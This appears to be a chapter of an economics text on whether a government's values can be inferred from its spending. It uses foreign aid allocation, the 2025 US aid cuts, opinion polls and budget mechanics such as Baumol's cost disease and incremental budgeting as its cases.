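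In 1998 the United States gave $8.8 billion in official development assistance (ODA), which was $33 per American, or 0.10 percent of national income. The 21 countries in the OECD's committee of donors together gave 0.24 percent of their combined national income, and the United States gave the smallest share.

### The last dollar at home and abroad

As with the clinic money, the US government has found the best split between home and Ethiopia when the last dollar is worth the same in both places. Let λ be the amount that another dollar of public money adds to W in each country when everyone there has full weight. Let b be the welfare weight on an Ethiopian's well-being relative to an American's, and let a be the share of aid that is lost on the way. In symbols:

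λ(US) = (1 − a) × b × λ(Ethiopia)

Rearranging gives:

b × (1 − a) = λ(US) / λ(Ethiopia)

The left side is the weight multiplied by the share of aid that arrives. To calculate the right side, the analyst needs a formula for well-being. The simplest is the natural logarithm of consumption, which makes an extra dollar worth 1 divided by what the person already consumes. The condition then becomes:

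weight × share arriving = recipient's consumption / donor's consumption

Suppose an aid recipient consumes $800 a year and a citizen of the donor country consumes $80,000, so that a dollar would do 100 times as much good for the recipient. A government that keeps the dollar at home may value the recipient's well-being at a hundredth of a citizen's. It may instead value the two equally but expect only one dollar in a hundred to arrive. It could also value the recipient's well-being at a tenth of a citizen's and expect a tenth of the money to arrive.

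The table compares this formula's results at the simulation's consumption levels with those of the full model, which also allows for inequality within countries and differences in the cost of living.

| Country | Average consumption | Weight × share arriving, logarithmic formula | Weight × share arriving, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $29,058 | 1 | 1 |
| France | $24,125 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
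| Poland | $4,041 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| India | $388 | 0.013 | 0.0035 |
| Ethiopia | $85 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |

The full model gives the average foreigner a weight of 0.16 relative to an American. The figure for Ethiopians is one two-thousandth. This could mean that the United States is almost totally indifferent to Ethiopians, or that it values them as highly as Americans but believes that only one dollar in 2,000 reaches them. If 5 percent of the money reached them, the weight would be 0.01.

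Kopczuk and colleagues mistakenly write in their introduction that the second reading requires 1/2000th of the transfer to be wasted. Such a small loss would not explain the low level of aid. Their later derivation correctly gives 1/2000th as the share that arrives. They prefer to treat the figures as a measure of how much waste Americans would have to believe in if they valued foreigners equally and still gave so little.

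Actual losses are far smaller than that. Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, cite accounts from Somalia in the early 1990s, where looters and armed groups took between 20 and 80 percent of food shipments. If 80 percent of all aid to Ethiopia were stolen, the implied weight would rise only from 1/2000 to 1/400. But aid can also arrive and do no good, and the calculation depends on how effective the donor believes aid is, which may be much more pessimistic than the truth.

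### The choice of formula

The implied weights depend heavily on v, which the analyst chooses. A higher v means assuming that a dollar does more good for the very poor, so the same amount of aid implies that the donor values them less. With a less egalitarian v of 0.5, India's figure rises from 0.0035 to 0.0235. With a v of 5, it falls to 0.0001. (In their discussion of these cases, Kopczuk and colleagues quote 0.32 and 0.19 for India, but those numbers come from the simulation with the world tax.) India's weight therefore varies by a factor of more than 200 with no change in US policy.

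The amount of aid, by contrast, has almost no effect on the weights. Kopczuk and colleagues took them from the simulation in which each country taxes and spends only within its own borders. Actual U.S. aid, at $33 per American, is close enough to zero for this to be a fair approximation. If the United States had sent its entire 1998 aid budget to India, each Indian would have received about $9, or 2 percent of the average income there. This would have raised India's weight in the logarithmic formula by about 2 percent.

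This happens because the method uses only the value of the last dollar spent. When the budget is split in the best way, that dollar is worth the same at home and abroad, so foreigners and citizens have the same weight in money terms if nothing is lost on the way. All the difference in the table comes from the assumption that a dollar adds more to a poor person's well-being. The figures mainly measure how poor Ethiopia and India are, and they assume that the United States chose its aid budget with this in mind. A country that doubled its aid would get nearly the same score.

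The world planner is a useful test because we know that the planner values everyone equally. Yet when Kopczuk and colleagues calculated the weights implied by the world tax, an Ethiopian counted for 0.26 of an American and the average foreigner for 0.38. The planner had to use one tax rate and one grant for the whole world, so it could not send an extra dollar to Ethiopia alone. An analyst who did not know about this restriction would wrongly conclude that the planner values an American about four times as much as an Ethiopian, even though the planner takes about half of what Americans earn and sends it abroad.

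The model omits some of the restrictions and opportunities that real governments face. Kopczuk and colleagues note that aid aimed at the poorest people within a poor country would do more good than the uniform grants in their simulation, so including such aid would push the implied weights even lower. The model also omits any effect of aid on later growth.

### Hoping that others will pay

The calculation treats the United States as if it were the only donor. But Americans who want Ethiopians to be better off also get what they want when Norway pays, and it costs them nothing. Each donor therefore has a reason to leave the giving to others, which economists call a free-rider problem. Kopczuk and colleagues acknowledge this problem with voluntary transfers between countries in the published version of their paper, *The Limitations of Decentralized World Redistribution* (2005).

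If 20 equally rich countries all count a poor foreigner's well-being at 1 percent of a citizen's, each one acting alone stops giving when a dollar does only 100 times as much good abroad as at home. Suppose they then sign a treaty under which all of them give an extra dollar whenever one does. The poor now receive 20 dollars for each dollar a country gives, so each country is willing to keep giving until a dollar does only five times as much good abroad. An analyst who applied the logarithmic formula would get a weight of 0.01 before the treaty and 0.2 after it, even though the countries cared no more about foreigners than before.

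Even without a treaty, the formula is right only if each donor takes the others' giving as fixed. Suppose the United States expects other donors to cut their aid by 50 cents for every extra dollar it gives. The poor would then gain only 50 cents from each extra dollar, so the implied weight would be 0.02 instead of 0.01. For food aid, at least, this expectation would have been wrong, since Nunn and Qian found no evidence that more food from the United States led other donors to give less.

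Other influences increase aid. *Buying Influence*, a study of development aid and donors' interests, argues that governments would give even less aid if it did not also benefit commercial and financial interests at home. An aid budget could therefore be smaller than citizens would want under a treaty and still include money they never wanted to spend.

### Allies and former colonies

How a donor divides its aid among countries should be easier to interpret, because that money is already going to foreigners. If donors cared most about need, the poorest people would generally get the most aid, but World Bank figures for the late 1990s, reproduced by Kopczuk and colleagues, suggest they did not. Aid from all donors came to about $175 per person in Israel, where the average income was $17,450. It was about $10 in Ethiopia, where the average income was $100, and $1.60 in India, where it was $450.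 By the logarithmic formula, a donor that gave to both Israel and India, and expected the same share of its aid to reach people in each, would have to value an Israeli's well-being about 39 times as much as an Indian's.

A more likely explanation is that donors were not choosing on the basis of well-being. *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (Alesina and Dollar, 2000) analysed how donor countries divided their bilateral aid, which goes directly from one government to another. It concluded that political and strategic considerations mattered as much as recipients' economic needs and policies. The abstract of an earlier draft made the stronger claim that politics mattered "much more". In both versions, colonial history and political alliances were the main determinants. Countries that became more democratic also received somewhat more aid, and donors differed considerably.

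A machine that inferred values directly from this pattern could conclude that people matter more to a donor if their country was once its colony. But aid might also be more effective in former colonies, for instance if the donor's officials know the language and the local institutions. A donor could then favour its former colonies while valuing all poor people equally. The payments are consistent with favouritism, effectiveness and strategy, just as the split of the clinic money was consistent with several sets of weights.

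### Votes on the Security Council

Better evidence comes from events that change the amount of aid but have little to do with need. Ten of the 15 seats on the United Nations Security Council, which can authorise sanctions and military action, rotate among countries that serve for two years and cannot be re-elected immediately. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares how much US aid each developing country received when it was on the council and when it was not, using records from 1946 to 2001.

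On average, US aid to a country was 59 percent higher while it had a seat on the UN Security Council, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Kuziemko and Werker divided the years into three groups by how much the council mattered, which they measured by counting New York Times articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Council members got essentially no extra aid in the years with the fewest articles and almost 170 percent more aid in the years with the most. For a typical developing country, the extra aid came to about $16 million a year on average and $45 million in a year when the council mattered most.

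Kuziemko and Werker conclude that the United States was paying for votes when it gave more aid to countries on the UN Security Council, though they could not test whether the aid changed any votes. Aid rose in the year of a country's election, stayed high during its term and returned almost to its earlier level afterwards. A seat may also draw attention to a country's needs, and countries may win seats when their influence in the world is growing, which also brings them aid. But attention and influence would probably have lasted longer than the increase in aid did. Countries also campaign for seats years ahead and can't know whether their term will coincide with a war.

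The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The calculation uses the logarithm of aid, so going from no aid to a modest amount counts as an enormous percentage increase. When Kuziemko and Werker left out years in which countries received no aid, the increase in busy years dropped to about 40 percent but was still statistically significant.

An AI system that treated these payments as evidence of compassion would infer that Americans care more about a country's people while that country has a vote on the UN Security Council, especially during an international crisis. The way the money is labeled could make the error worse. Aid to council members from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, rose by 63 percent in years when the council was busy, while most other UN agencies showed no clear pattern. Every UNICEF director since 1947 had been American. The accounts would record this aid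 as spending on children even if its purpose was to win a vote on Iraq.

### Harvests and headlines

Food aid can depend on the weather in the donor country. Nunn and Qian describe how the US supported wheat farmers between 1971 and 2006 by buying their crop at a set price. In good years the government accumulated a surplus and shipped much of it to poor countries, usually in the calendar year after the harvest. Needier countries tended to get more food over the long run, but the amount from year to year depended largely on how much wheat American farmers had grown.

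The United States shipped more wheat as aid in the year after a good harvest because the wheat cost less to give away. The government had already bought it to support farm prices, so donating it required little further sacrifice, even though the aid accounts valued it at about $275 a ton. An AI system that looked only at shipments would wrongly conclude that Americans cared more about hungry people in those years. To infer anything about compassion from the shipments, it would need to know what the government would otherwise have done with the wheat.

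Nunn and Qian used the harvests to study whether food aid prolongs wars. Across 125 countries, they compared those that regularly received US food aid with those that rarely did, and checked whether conflict increased more in the first group after large harvests. For a country with average levels of aid and conflict, they estimated that 10 percent more food aid raised the chance of a civil conflict in a given year by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 17.6 percent. The aid seemed to prolong existing conflicts rather than start new ones. An AI system that assumed donors want whatever their aid produces would wrongly infer that Americans wanted these conflicts to last longer.

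Later research casts doubt on the estimate. Christian and Barrett, in *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, argue that wheat production and conflict followed trends over these decades that could match by chance. In their simulations, Nunn and Qian's method could find that aid causes conflict even when aid had no effect or reduced conflict. A later version, *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* (2024), adds that cycles that happen to match can also make an irrelevant factor look like a strong cause. A statistical link between harvests and food shipments should therefore also be treated with caution, although the rules for buying and donating surplus wheat are independent evidence of that link.

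Disaster relief depends partly on what else is in the news. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined the US response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games. Because the Olympics don't affect how severe a disaster is, the likely explanation is that they crowd it out of the news, and that officials respond to disasters they see covered. Taken at face value, the relief record would imply that the US places less value on the lives of foreign disaster victims during the Olympics.

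### Donors that do follow need

These studies show that considerations other than need can change who receives aid, but they don't show that need is irrelevant. Sawada, Yamada and Kurosaki (2008), in *Is Aid Allocation Consistent with Global Poverty Reduction?*, tested the grants of 11 donor countries in two periods, 1996 to 1999 and 2001 to 2004. In their model, a donor whose only aim was to reduce poverty would give more per person to countries that have more poverty or use aid more effectively. The grants of Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were consistent with this aim in both periods. The United States was also tested but is not on that list. Sawada and colleagues also cite a 1984 study by Behrman and Sah, which estimated a social welfare function from aid and found that donors as a group were averse to inequality between countries.

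Donors whose grants are consistent with fighting poverty could still have other motives. Sawada and colleagues found that countries with large populations received less aid per person, which they interpret as a sign that strategic motives may also have played a part. A donor that wants friendly governments has reason to spread its money over many small countries, since each has a government to win over. An AI system that ignored this motive would infer that the donor values people less if they live in populous countries.

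The test also takes the size of each donor's aid budget as given. A country could pass by giving one dollar a year, as long as it went where poverty was worst. How a donor divides its aid can therefore show how it ranks poor foreigners against one another, but not how much it values them relative to its own citizens.

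## Did values change when aid was cut in 2025?

In 2025 the United States cut its aid by more than half, and most other donors gave less too. Pollsters were asking Americans about aid over the same period, so the cuts can test any rule for inferring values from spending. If a rule implies that Americans' concern for foreigners collapsed, their poll answers should show some sign of it.

### How much aid fell

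Members of the OECD's donor committee gave $174.3 billion in ODA in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That was 23.1 percent less than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, the largest annual drop on record. An OECD press release (2026) puts the 2024 total at $215.1 billion, so the drop in unadjusted dollars was about 19 percent. ODA fell from 0.34 percent of the donors' combined national income to 0.26 percent.

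The United States accounted for three quarters of the decline. Its ODA fell by 56.9 percent to $29.0 billion, which implies about $67 billion the year before at the same prices. Germany cut its aid by 17.4 percent, France and the United Kingdom by about 11 percent each, and Japan by 5.6 percent. Eight of the 34 members gave more. These figures are preliminary; the final ones are due in December 2026 and were not yet available on 5 December. Revisions could change the ranking of donors, since Germany overtook the United States by only $135 million, but they are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

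Some of the decline has little to do with anyone's values. ODA includes what donors spend on refugees inside their own borders, which came to $23.0 billion in 2025, or 13.2 percent of the total. These costs can fall because fewer people need shelter. Lower refugee costs were a major reason aid fell in Ireland (by 22.5 percent) and Poland (by 19.0 percent). New Zealand's aid fell by 12.8 percent, partly because of when payments came due in its three-year budget cycle.

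The figures also count loans in two ways. The headline total includes only the gift portion of a loan, but the preliminary figures for each recipient include the whole loan, minus repayments. In 2025 European Union institutions lent Ukraine $20.4 billion on terms that made the gift portion $2.4 billion. Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donors, including the full loan, compared with $29.2 billion for all of sub-Saharan Africa. An AI system that used these totals to measure donors' concern would treat money that the lenders expect to get back as if it were a gift.

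The US government's own accounts show a smaller cut, of roughly 35 percent instead of 57. DeSilver (2026), in *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration*, reports that federal agencies paid out $47.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about $26 billion less than the year before. That fiscal year began in October 2024, more than three months before the cuts, and the accounts include military aid, which ODA leaves out.

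### Who made the decision

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a review of foreign development aid for efficiency and "consistency with United States foreign policy", and a 90-day pause in new commitments and payments. The order, published by the White House, made the president's budget office responsible for enforcing the pause. The State Department went beyond the order by also pausing most humanitarian and security aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Assistance Review* (2025). The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most aid programmes, told the organisations it funded to stop work. By early March, the administration had cancelled more than 90 percent of USAID's contracts and grants, and it then dismantled the agency.

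Congress had already appropriated the money and did not vote on the pause. It later passed the Rescissions Act of 2025 (*119th Congress Public Law 28*), which cancelled some of the funds it had approved for 2024 and 2025. USAFacts' *What's in the Rescissions Act of 2025?* (2025) puts the foreign aid portion at about $7.9 billion. This is less than a third of the $26 billion drop in payments, though the comparison is rough because agencies often spend money after the year for which Congress approved it. The change in an AI system's data would therefore be much smaller if it learned from appropriations rather than payments.

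The president asked Congress to cancel another $4 billion, so late in the fiscal year that the money could expire before Congress responded. On 26 September the Supreme Court temporarily let the administration withhold it, as reported in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court allows Trump to withhold $4B in foreign aid*. (The journal's publisher, the American Bar Association, was one of the plaintiffs.) The order was largely about whether the plaintiffs could sue. Congress's auditors and the president's budget office still disagree about whether making such late requests is legal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*.

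Voters had some influence on the aid cuts. Trump had made cutting aid a central campaign promise, according to *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid* (Shalal, 2026). But people who voted for him because of prices or immigration also got the aid cuts, so the election result does not show how many of his voters wanted them.

### Two rules, two answers

The simplest way to infer values from a budget is to assume that concern is proportional to spending. US foreign aid fell by 57 percent in 2025, so this rule implies that US concern for foreigners fell by the same percentage.

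The other rule is the logarithmic formula from the discussion of world redistribution, which sets the welfare weight on a foreigner's well-being equal to the recipient's consumption divided by the donor's, if all the aid arrives. Suppose that US aid goes to a billion people who live on $800 a year before aid, and that Americans consume $80,000 each. Aid of $67 billion then gives each recipient $67, and aid of $29 billion gives each one $29:

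Weight before the cuts = (800 + 67) / 80,000 = 0.0108

Weight after the cuts = (800 + 29) / 80,000 = 0.0104

The weight falls by about 4 percent. Both rules use the same aid figures, so the difference between a collapse and almost no change comes entirely from the choice of rule.

The gap arises because the logarithmic formula includes the recipients' income from sources other than US aid, which is the $800 in both lines. Without that income, the formula would also give a fall of 57 percent. The formula in the clinic example left out any health care that the districts had apart from the council's clinics. The result also depends on how many people share the aid, as the table shows.

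| Recipients | Income before aid | Weight before the cuts | Weight after the cuts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | −57% |
| 100 million | $800 | 0.0184 | 0.0136 | −26% |
| 1 billion | $800 | 0.0108 | 0.0104 | −4% |

Neither rule is a good guide to what happened. The first is too sensitive to changes in spending. ODA rose by 32.7 percent between 2019 and 2023, as donors responded to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but by 2025 it was 4.2 percent below its 2019 level. Under the first rule, we would infer that people in rich countries became a third more compassionate in four years and lost all of that gain in the next two. Greater need is a more natural explanation, at least for the rise.

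The logarithmic formula hardly reacts to aid cuts because it mainly measures how poor the recipients are. Even if the United States had ended all its aid, the weight would have fallen by only 8 percent, to 0.01. A nearly unchanged weight is therefore weak evidence that values stayed the same.

Even the 4 percent might not be a change in values, since the formula can't separate the weight from the share of aid that the donor expects to arrive. If officials expected every dollar to arrive in 2024 but only about 95 cents of each dollar in 2025, the weight did not change. The State Department did call existing global health programmes "inefficient and wasteful". Both rules also assume that the government spent exactly what it wanted to each year, which is hard to believe of a year when the president and Congress had approved different amounts.

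### Opinion before and after the cuts

KFF, a health policy research organisation, regularly asks respondents whether the United States should play the leading role, a major role, a minor role or no role in improving health in developing countries. In February 2025, 50 percent wanted a leading or major role (KFF, 2025). In April 2026, 45 percent did, the lowest share since KFF began asking in 2016 (KFF, 2026).

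Each poll had about 1,300 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin on the change is about 4 points. The five-point drop is barely too large to attribute to chance. Democrats account for much of it. The share of Democrats who wanted at least a major role fell from 69 to 58 percent, while the Republican share rose from 32 to 35 percent, which is well within the margin of error.

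One would expect a different pattern if changing values had caused the cuts. The pause began a month before the first of these polls, and the drop came afterwards, mostly among Democrats, whose party opposed the president. KFF does not explain why Democrats changed their answers. Some may have come to care less about health abroad. Others may not have wanted this administration to lead anything, since the question was about a role for the United States and did not specify who would be in charge.

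The poll doesn't show which of the two rules is closer to the truth, either. A five-point drop in the share of people who want a large role can't be converted into a welfare weight, and the question does not mention money. But the poll is evidence against the idea that concern for foreigners fell by more than half. Many Americans may not have noticed the cuts. When KFF asked in 2026 whether the administration had reduced aid spending, 36 percent said they did not know enough to say.

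### Too much, but ten times more

Opinion about the amount of aid is harder to interpret than opinion about the country's role. *Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026) collects surveys from more than three decades that asked "what percentage of the federal budget is spent on foreign aid". The typical answer was 20 to 25 percent, while the true figure was always about 1 percent or less. Some of the surveys also asked what percentage the government should spend, "if any", and the typical answer was about 10 percent. That series ends in 2010, but in *Americans on Foreign Aid* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), a University of Maryland survey from February 2025, the median respondent guessed 20 percent and preferred 10. Even the median Republican preferred 5 percent, and 89 percent of all respondents wanted at least 1 percent.

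Yet in KFF's poll that month, 58 percent said the country had been spending too much on aid before Trump took office. Someone who believes that aid takes 20 percent of the budget and wants it to take 10 will say that spending is too high, even though 10 percent would be ten times the actual amount. An AI system could infer that Americans want less aid from their answers about whether spending is too high, or that they want far more from their answers about what share of the budget aid should take.

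The 10 percent figure is not a reliable target. The government spent $6.93 trillion in fiscal 2024, so a tenth would be about $690 billion, roughly four times what all the donors on the OECD committee gave in 2025. Most Americans are unlikely to want this. They probably picked a number that seemed modest next to their guess of actual spending.

People also overestimate other small programmes. In a 2013 YouGov survey described by Goldberg and Woodworth, respondents had to divide the whole budget so that their answers added up to 100 percent. They gave foreign aid 7 percent, when the actual share was 0.9, and public broadcasting 3 percent, when the actual share was 0.1. The error on aid was much smaller than in open-ended surveys, so part of the usual 20 percent estimate comes from how the question is asked. But arithmetic doesn't explain the whole error, because many people also misjudge which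 programmes are small. In YouGov's *Foreign Aid poll results* (2025), only 26 percent of Americans correctly chose foreign aid as the smallest of four programmes, while 24 percent chose Social Security, which takes about a quarter of the budget.

### When people learn the true figure

Correcting the mistake about the amount changed many people's answers, but a wide partisan gap remained. In KFF's February 2025 poll, the share of respondents who said "too much" is spent on aid fell from 58 to 34 percent after they heard that aid is about 1 percent of the budget, and the share who said "too little" rose from 11 to 28 percent. KFF's *Two Thirds Believe Dissolving USAID Will Lead to More Illness and Death* (2025) reports that 50 percent of Republicans, 39 percent of independents and 15 percent of Democrats still said "too much."

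Goldberg and Woodworth found that, among people who first said "too much", Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely in 2000 to keep that answer after hearing the figure. By 2025, 62 percent of the Republicans kept it, compared with 34 percent of the Democrats. Most of those who changed their answer moved to "about right", not to "too little".

People's guesses about aid's share of the budget also predict their opinions less well than one might expect. Goldberg and Woodworth estimate that 63 percent of people who put aid at 60 percent of the budget think it is too high, compared with 36 percent of those who correctly put it at 1 percent. A mistake about the total cannot explain why those 36 percent object. They may think that aid doesn't work, that other countries should pay, or that the government owes foreigners nothing.

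A June 2026 poll found much more support for foreign aid. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *An American Perspective on Foreign Aid* (2026), 9 percent of respondents thought spending 1 percent of the budget on aid was too much, 41 percent thought it was about right, and 37 percent thought it was too little. The foundation, which supports foreign aid, commissioned the poll, and the report includes advice on how to argue for aid. The polling company, Echelon Insights, surveyed 2,022 likely voters from an online pool, whereas KFF used random sampling to represent all adults.

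The order of the questions may matter as much as the sample. KFF's respondents gave an opinion before hearing the true figure, and some may have stuck to that opinion to be consistent. Rockefeller's respondents first considered specific purposes, such as disaster relief and disease prevention, which nearly everyone likes.

The Rockefeller poll also asked, before revealing the true figure, whether people would support spending 2 percent of the budget on aid. Seven in ten said yes, and the report notes that 2 percent would be double the earlier budget. But only 31 percent of respondents had guessed that aid was below 5 percent. Most of the others would have seen 2 percent as a deep cut, so their support is not evidence that they wanted more aid.

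### Concern, waste and trade-offs

Even a well-informed opinion about the total would mix values with beliefs about what aid does. In KFF's 2026 poll, 59 percent of Americans said the administration's changes had been bad for the health of people in developing countries. Among Republicans, only 30 percent agreed, while 42 percent saw no effect and 28 percent thought the changes had helped. Someone who believes the cuts hurt nobody can support them and still care a great deal about foreigners. Some Republicans may have adopted this belief because they supported the president, in which case it reveals little about why they approved of the cuts.

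The Maryland survey gave people arguments for and against aid. About two thirds found it convincing that the United States has a moral responsibility to help poor countries. Three quarters were convinced that waste and corruption keep most aid from the people who need it, and nearly eight in ten that problems at home are more important. Many people must therefore have found all three arguments convincing. The welfare weight formula combines these same considerations into one number, and a person who accepts all of them could reasonably want either more aid or less.

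Opinions also vary with the purpose and the country. In YouGov's poll, 46 percent said the government gave too much aid to developing countries, but 73 percent supported aid after disasters and 57 percent supported aid to relieve poverty. Only 38 percent supported military assistance. Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid* shows that the 1 percent figure the Maryland researchers gave their respondents includes military aid, so people may have been judging a total that combined aid they liked with aid they didn't. Support for aid was 39 percent for Ethiopia and 18 percent for Afghanistan, although both countries are very poor. A single weight for "foreigners" would hide this difference.

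None of these surveys measured how much people would give up at home for a given benefit abroad. The Maryland researchers came closest. They told respondents that aid costs the median taxpayer about $60 a year, but they did not vary the cost or say how much good the money would do. A survey of Americans that varied the amounts, as the survey of Mexican residents did, could specify both the cost to a taxpayer and the sum that reaches a family in Ethiopia. That would separate how much people value helping the family from how much aid they expect to be wasted.

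## What changes spending when values stay the same?

Even if a country's citizens all held the same values and its officials carried them out faithfully, its budget would still change from year to year, sometimes by a lot. Prices rise, earlier spending commitments come due, officials have time to review only a few programmes at once, and governments replace one policy tool with another. An analyst has to allow for all of this before attributing a change in spending to a change in values.

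### When prices rise

Suppose the town council spends $6 million a year on road repair and $4 million on teaching. Over the next 25 years, better machines let a road crew repair twice as many miles in an hour, and wages in the town double. Repairing a mile of road costs the same as before, because each worker earns twice as much and repairs twice as much. Teachers' pay also doubles, since otherwise they would leave for other jobs. But a teacher still takes one class at a time, so an hour of teaching costs twice as much. The table shows what happens to spending if the council keeps buying the same amount of each.

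| | At the start | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Road repair | $6 million | $6 million |
| Teaching | $4 million | $8 million |
| Teaching's share of the budget | 40% | 57% |

Children get no more teaching than before, and nobody cares more about schools than they used to. The town can afford the bill because incomes have doubled while the budget has grown by only 40 percent.

The economist William Baumol described this mechanism in the 1960s. The standard example is a string quartet, which still needs four players for as long as the piece lasts. Health care and education have a milder version of the problem, because much of what patients and pupils need is another person's time.

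When the price of teaching doubles, the council spends more on education only if it cuts teaching hours by less than half. Halving the hours would keep spending at $4 million, and cutting them further would reduce it.

The logarithmic formula from the clinic example assumes that the council buys exactly half as many hours. If the benefit is k × ln(hours), and hours equal spending divided by price, then:

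benefit = k × ln(spending) − k × ln(price)

The council can't change the last term, so another dollar is still worth k divided by spending, whatever the price. Under this formula, a council with constant values would always split its spending the same way. An analyst who applied the formula to the table would wrongly conclude that the council's weight on teaching, relative to roads, had doubled.

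Measuring services in hours or visits instead of dollars avoids this mistake, but quality also changes. A hospital bill today can include treatments that nobody could buy 20 years ago. Spending on the main US federal health programmes rose from 3.7 percent of the economy in 2005 to 6.0 percent in 2025, according to figures that Ready, Salazar and Verboon (2026) prepared for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. About half a percentage point of the increase went to insurance tax credits and related spending that did not exist in 2005, so Congress must have made a new decision to fund them. The rest reflects a combination of higher prices, better treatments, wider eligibility and an older population. Ageing raises spending even if the rules stay the same, because more people qualify.

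### Old promises

In fiscal 2025 the US federal government spent $7.01 trillion. Mandatory spending, which mostly pays benefits to anyone who meets conditions in existing law, was $4.17 trillion, and interest on the national debt was $970 billion. Together they made up 73 percent of all spending, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), which projected 75 percent for 2026. The Congressional Research Service explains that annual appropriations control only the rest, which is called discretionary spending. Nearly half of that goes to defence, which leaves 14 percent of the budget for everything else Congress decides each year, including most foreign aid.

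The committed part is also growing. Federal spending is projected to rise by $4 trillion by 2036, and the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *90% of Spending Growth Will Come From Health, Retirement, Veterans, & Interest* attributes 90 percent of the increase to the four items in its title. The underlying CBO projections assume that current laws stay in place. If they prove right, an analyst who compares the budgets of 2026 and 2036 will see spending shift towards retired people and bondholders, even if Congress has passed no law to cause it.

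Interest payments are especially poor evidence of values, because they depend on past borrowing and current interest rates. The public held $30.2 trillion of US federal debt in 2025. If the average rate on that debt rose by one percentage point, the government would eventually pay about $300 billion more a year, well over what all the donors on the OECD's Development Assistance Committee gave in aid in 2025.

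Congress can amend or repeal a benefit law whenever it likes, so one could argue that leaving the law alone is also a choice. But this choice reveals less than a fresh decision would, because change has costs. Take the clinic example with equally useful clinics, and suppose the council stops favouring Riverside. Moving from $6 million and $4 million to an equal split would then add benefits of:

6 × (2 ln 5 − ln 6 − ln 4) ≈ 0.245

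That is about $245,000 a year. If closing clinics and moving staff would cost more than this is worth, the council will keep the split, and an analyst will still calculate a weight of 1.5 for Riverside long after the council has stopped favouring it.

Promises are another reason a government may not change its spending. People who expect a pension save less and retire earlier, so a government may keep paying pensions because it values keeping its word, even if it doesn't think a dollar does more good for a retired person than for a child.

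A budget combines decisions from many years. Congress created Social Security, the public pension, in 1935, and Medicare, the health programme for older people, in 1965. Later Congresses amended both, but almost nobody who voted in 1935 is still alive. Spending on these programmes reflects the values of the people who wrote the rules and the willingness of everyone since to leave most of the rules in place.

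### Last year's figures

Even when Congress sets an amount every year, it rarely starts from zero. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964) that nobody has the time or knowledge to weigh thousands of programmes against one another. Officials therefore accept most of last year's amount, which Wildavsky called the base, and argue about small increases or cuts. They also expect each agency to get a fair share of any general rise. Even officials who faithfully followed the public's values would need these shortcuts, because they would have the same limits on time and knowledge.

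Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, show that a budget made in this way grows exponentially. If g is the yearly increase, then after t years:

budget = first budget × (1 + g)^t

Two programmes that start at $100 million and $50 million and grow by 3 percent a year will reach about $181 million and $90 million after 20 years, with the first still twice as large as the second. Those 20 years of data may be evidence of only one decision about the programmes' relative importance.

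In records of US government spending from 1791 to 2010, Bryan Jones and colleagues found three periods that fit this pattern in its pure form, separated by wars or economic collapses. Spending on individual programmes also changes suddenly. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues examined yearly budget changes in several countries and found more tiny changes, more huge ones and fewer moderate ones than in a bell curve.

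They proposed that the changes follow a power law, a simple formula for how quickly large changes become rarer as they get larger. Jones later cautioned, with Fatke and Breunig in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020), that the graphs researchers use to spot power laws can mislead them. The exact formula is therefore in doubt, but the pattern of many tiny changes and a few huge ones does not depend on it.

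A likely reason spending changes when values don't is that governments can attend to only a few problems at a time. A town may spend the same amount on flood defences for 15 years while the river gets more dangerous, then triple the amount after a flood. The residents may have cared about their homes just as much throughout. An analyst would be wrong to infer indifference from the flat years or sudden concern from the increase, which probably came from new information and overdue attention. To interpret a budget line, the analyst needs to know when someone last reviewed it seriously and what they believed at the time.

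### Other ways to pursue the same aim

A government can often get what it wants without spending much. Suppose the council wants 1,000 houses raised above flood level, which costs $50,000 per house. It could use any of the four tools in this table.

| Tool | Who pays the $50 million at first | What appears as spending |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to homeowners | Taxpayers | $50 million |
| A tax credit for the full cost | Taxpayers, through lost revenue | Nothing |
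| A rule that owners must raise their houses | Homeowners | Inspectors' pay |
| A guarantee on private loans, with fees of 2% and expected losses of 1% | Homeowners, with borrowed money | A saving of $0.5 million |

The houses end up equally safe in every row. The council's choice of tool may show who it thinks should pay, but its spending is a poor guide to how much it cares about floods.

Tax breaks can serve the same goals as spending, but they reduce revenue and do not count as spending. The exclusion of pension contributions from taxable income, for example, supports retirement as a public pension does. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which analyses tax bills for the US Congress, describes tax breaks as possible "alternative means of accomplishing similar budget policy objectives", in a passage quoted by the Peterson Foundation. The Joint Committee expects US tax breaks to be worth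 $2.3 trillion in 2026, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*. The Peterson Foundation's *7 key charts on tax breaks* puts the 2025 figure at $2.2 trillion, more than the cost of any federal programme. That figure also exceeds the $1.87 trillion of discretionary spending that year.

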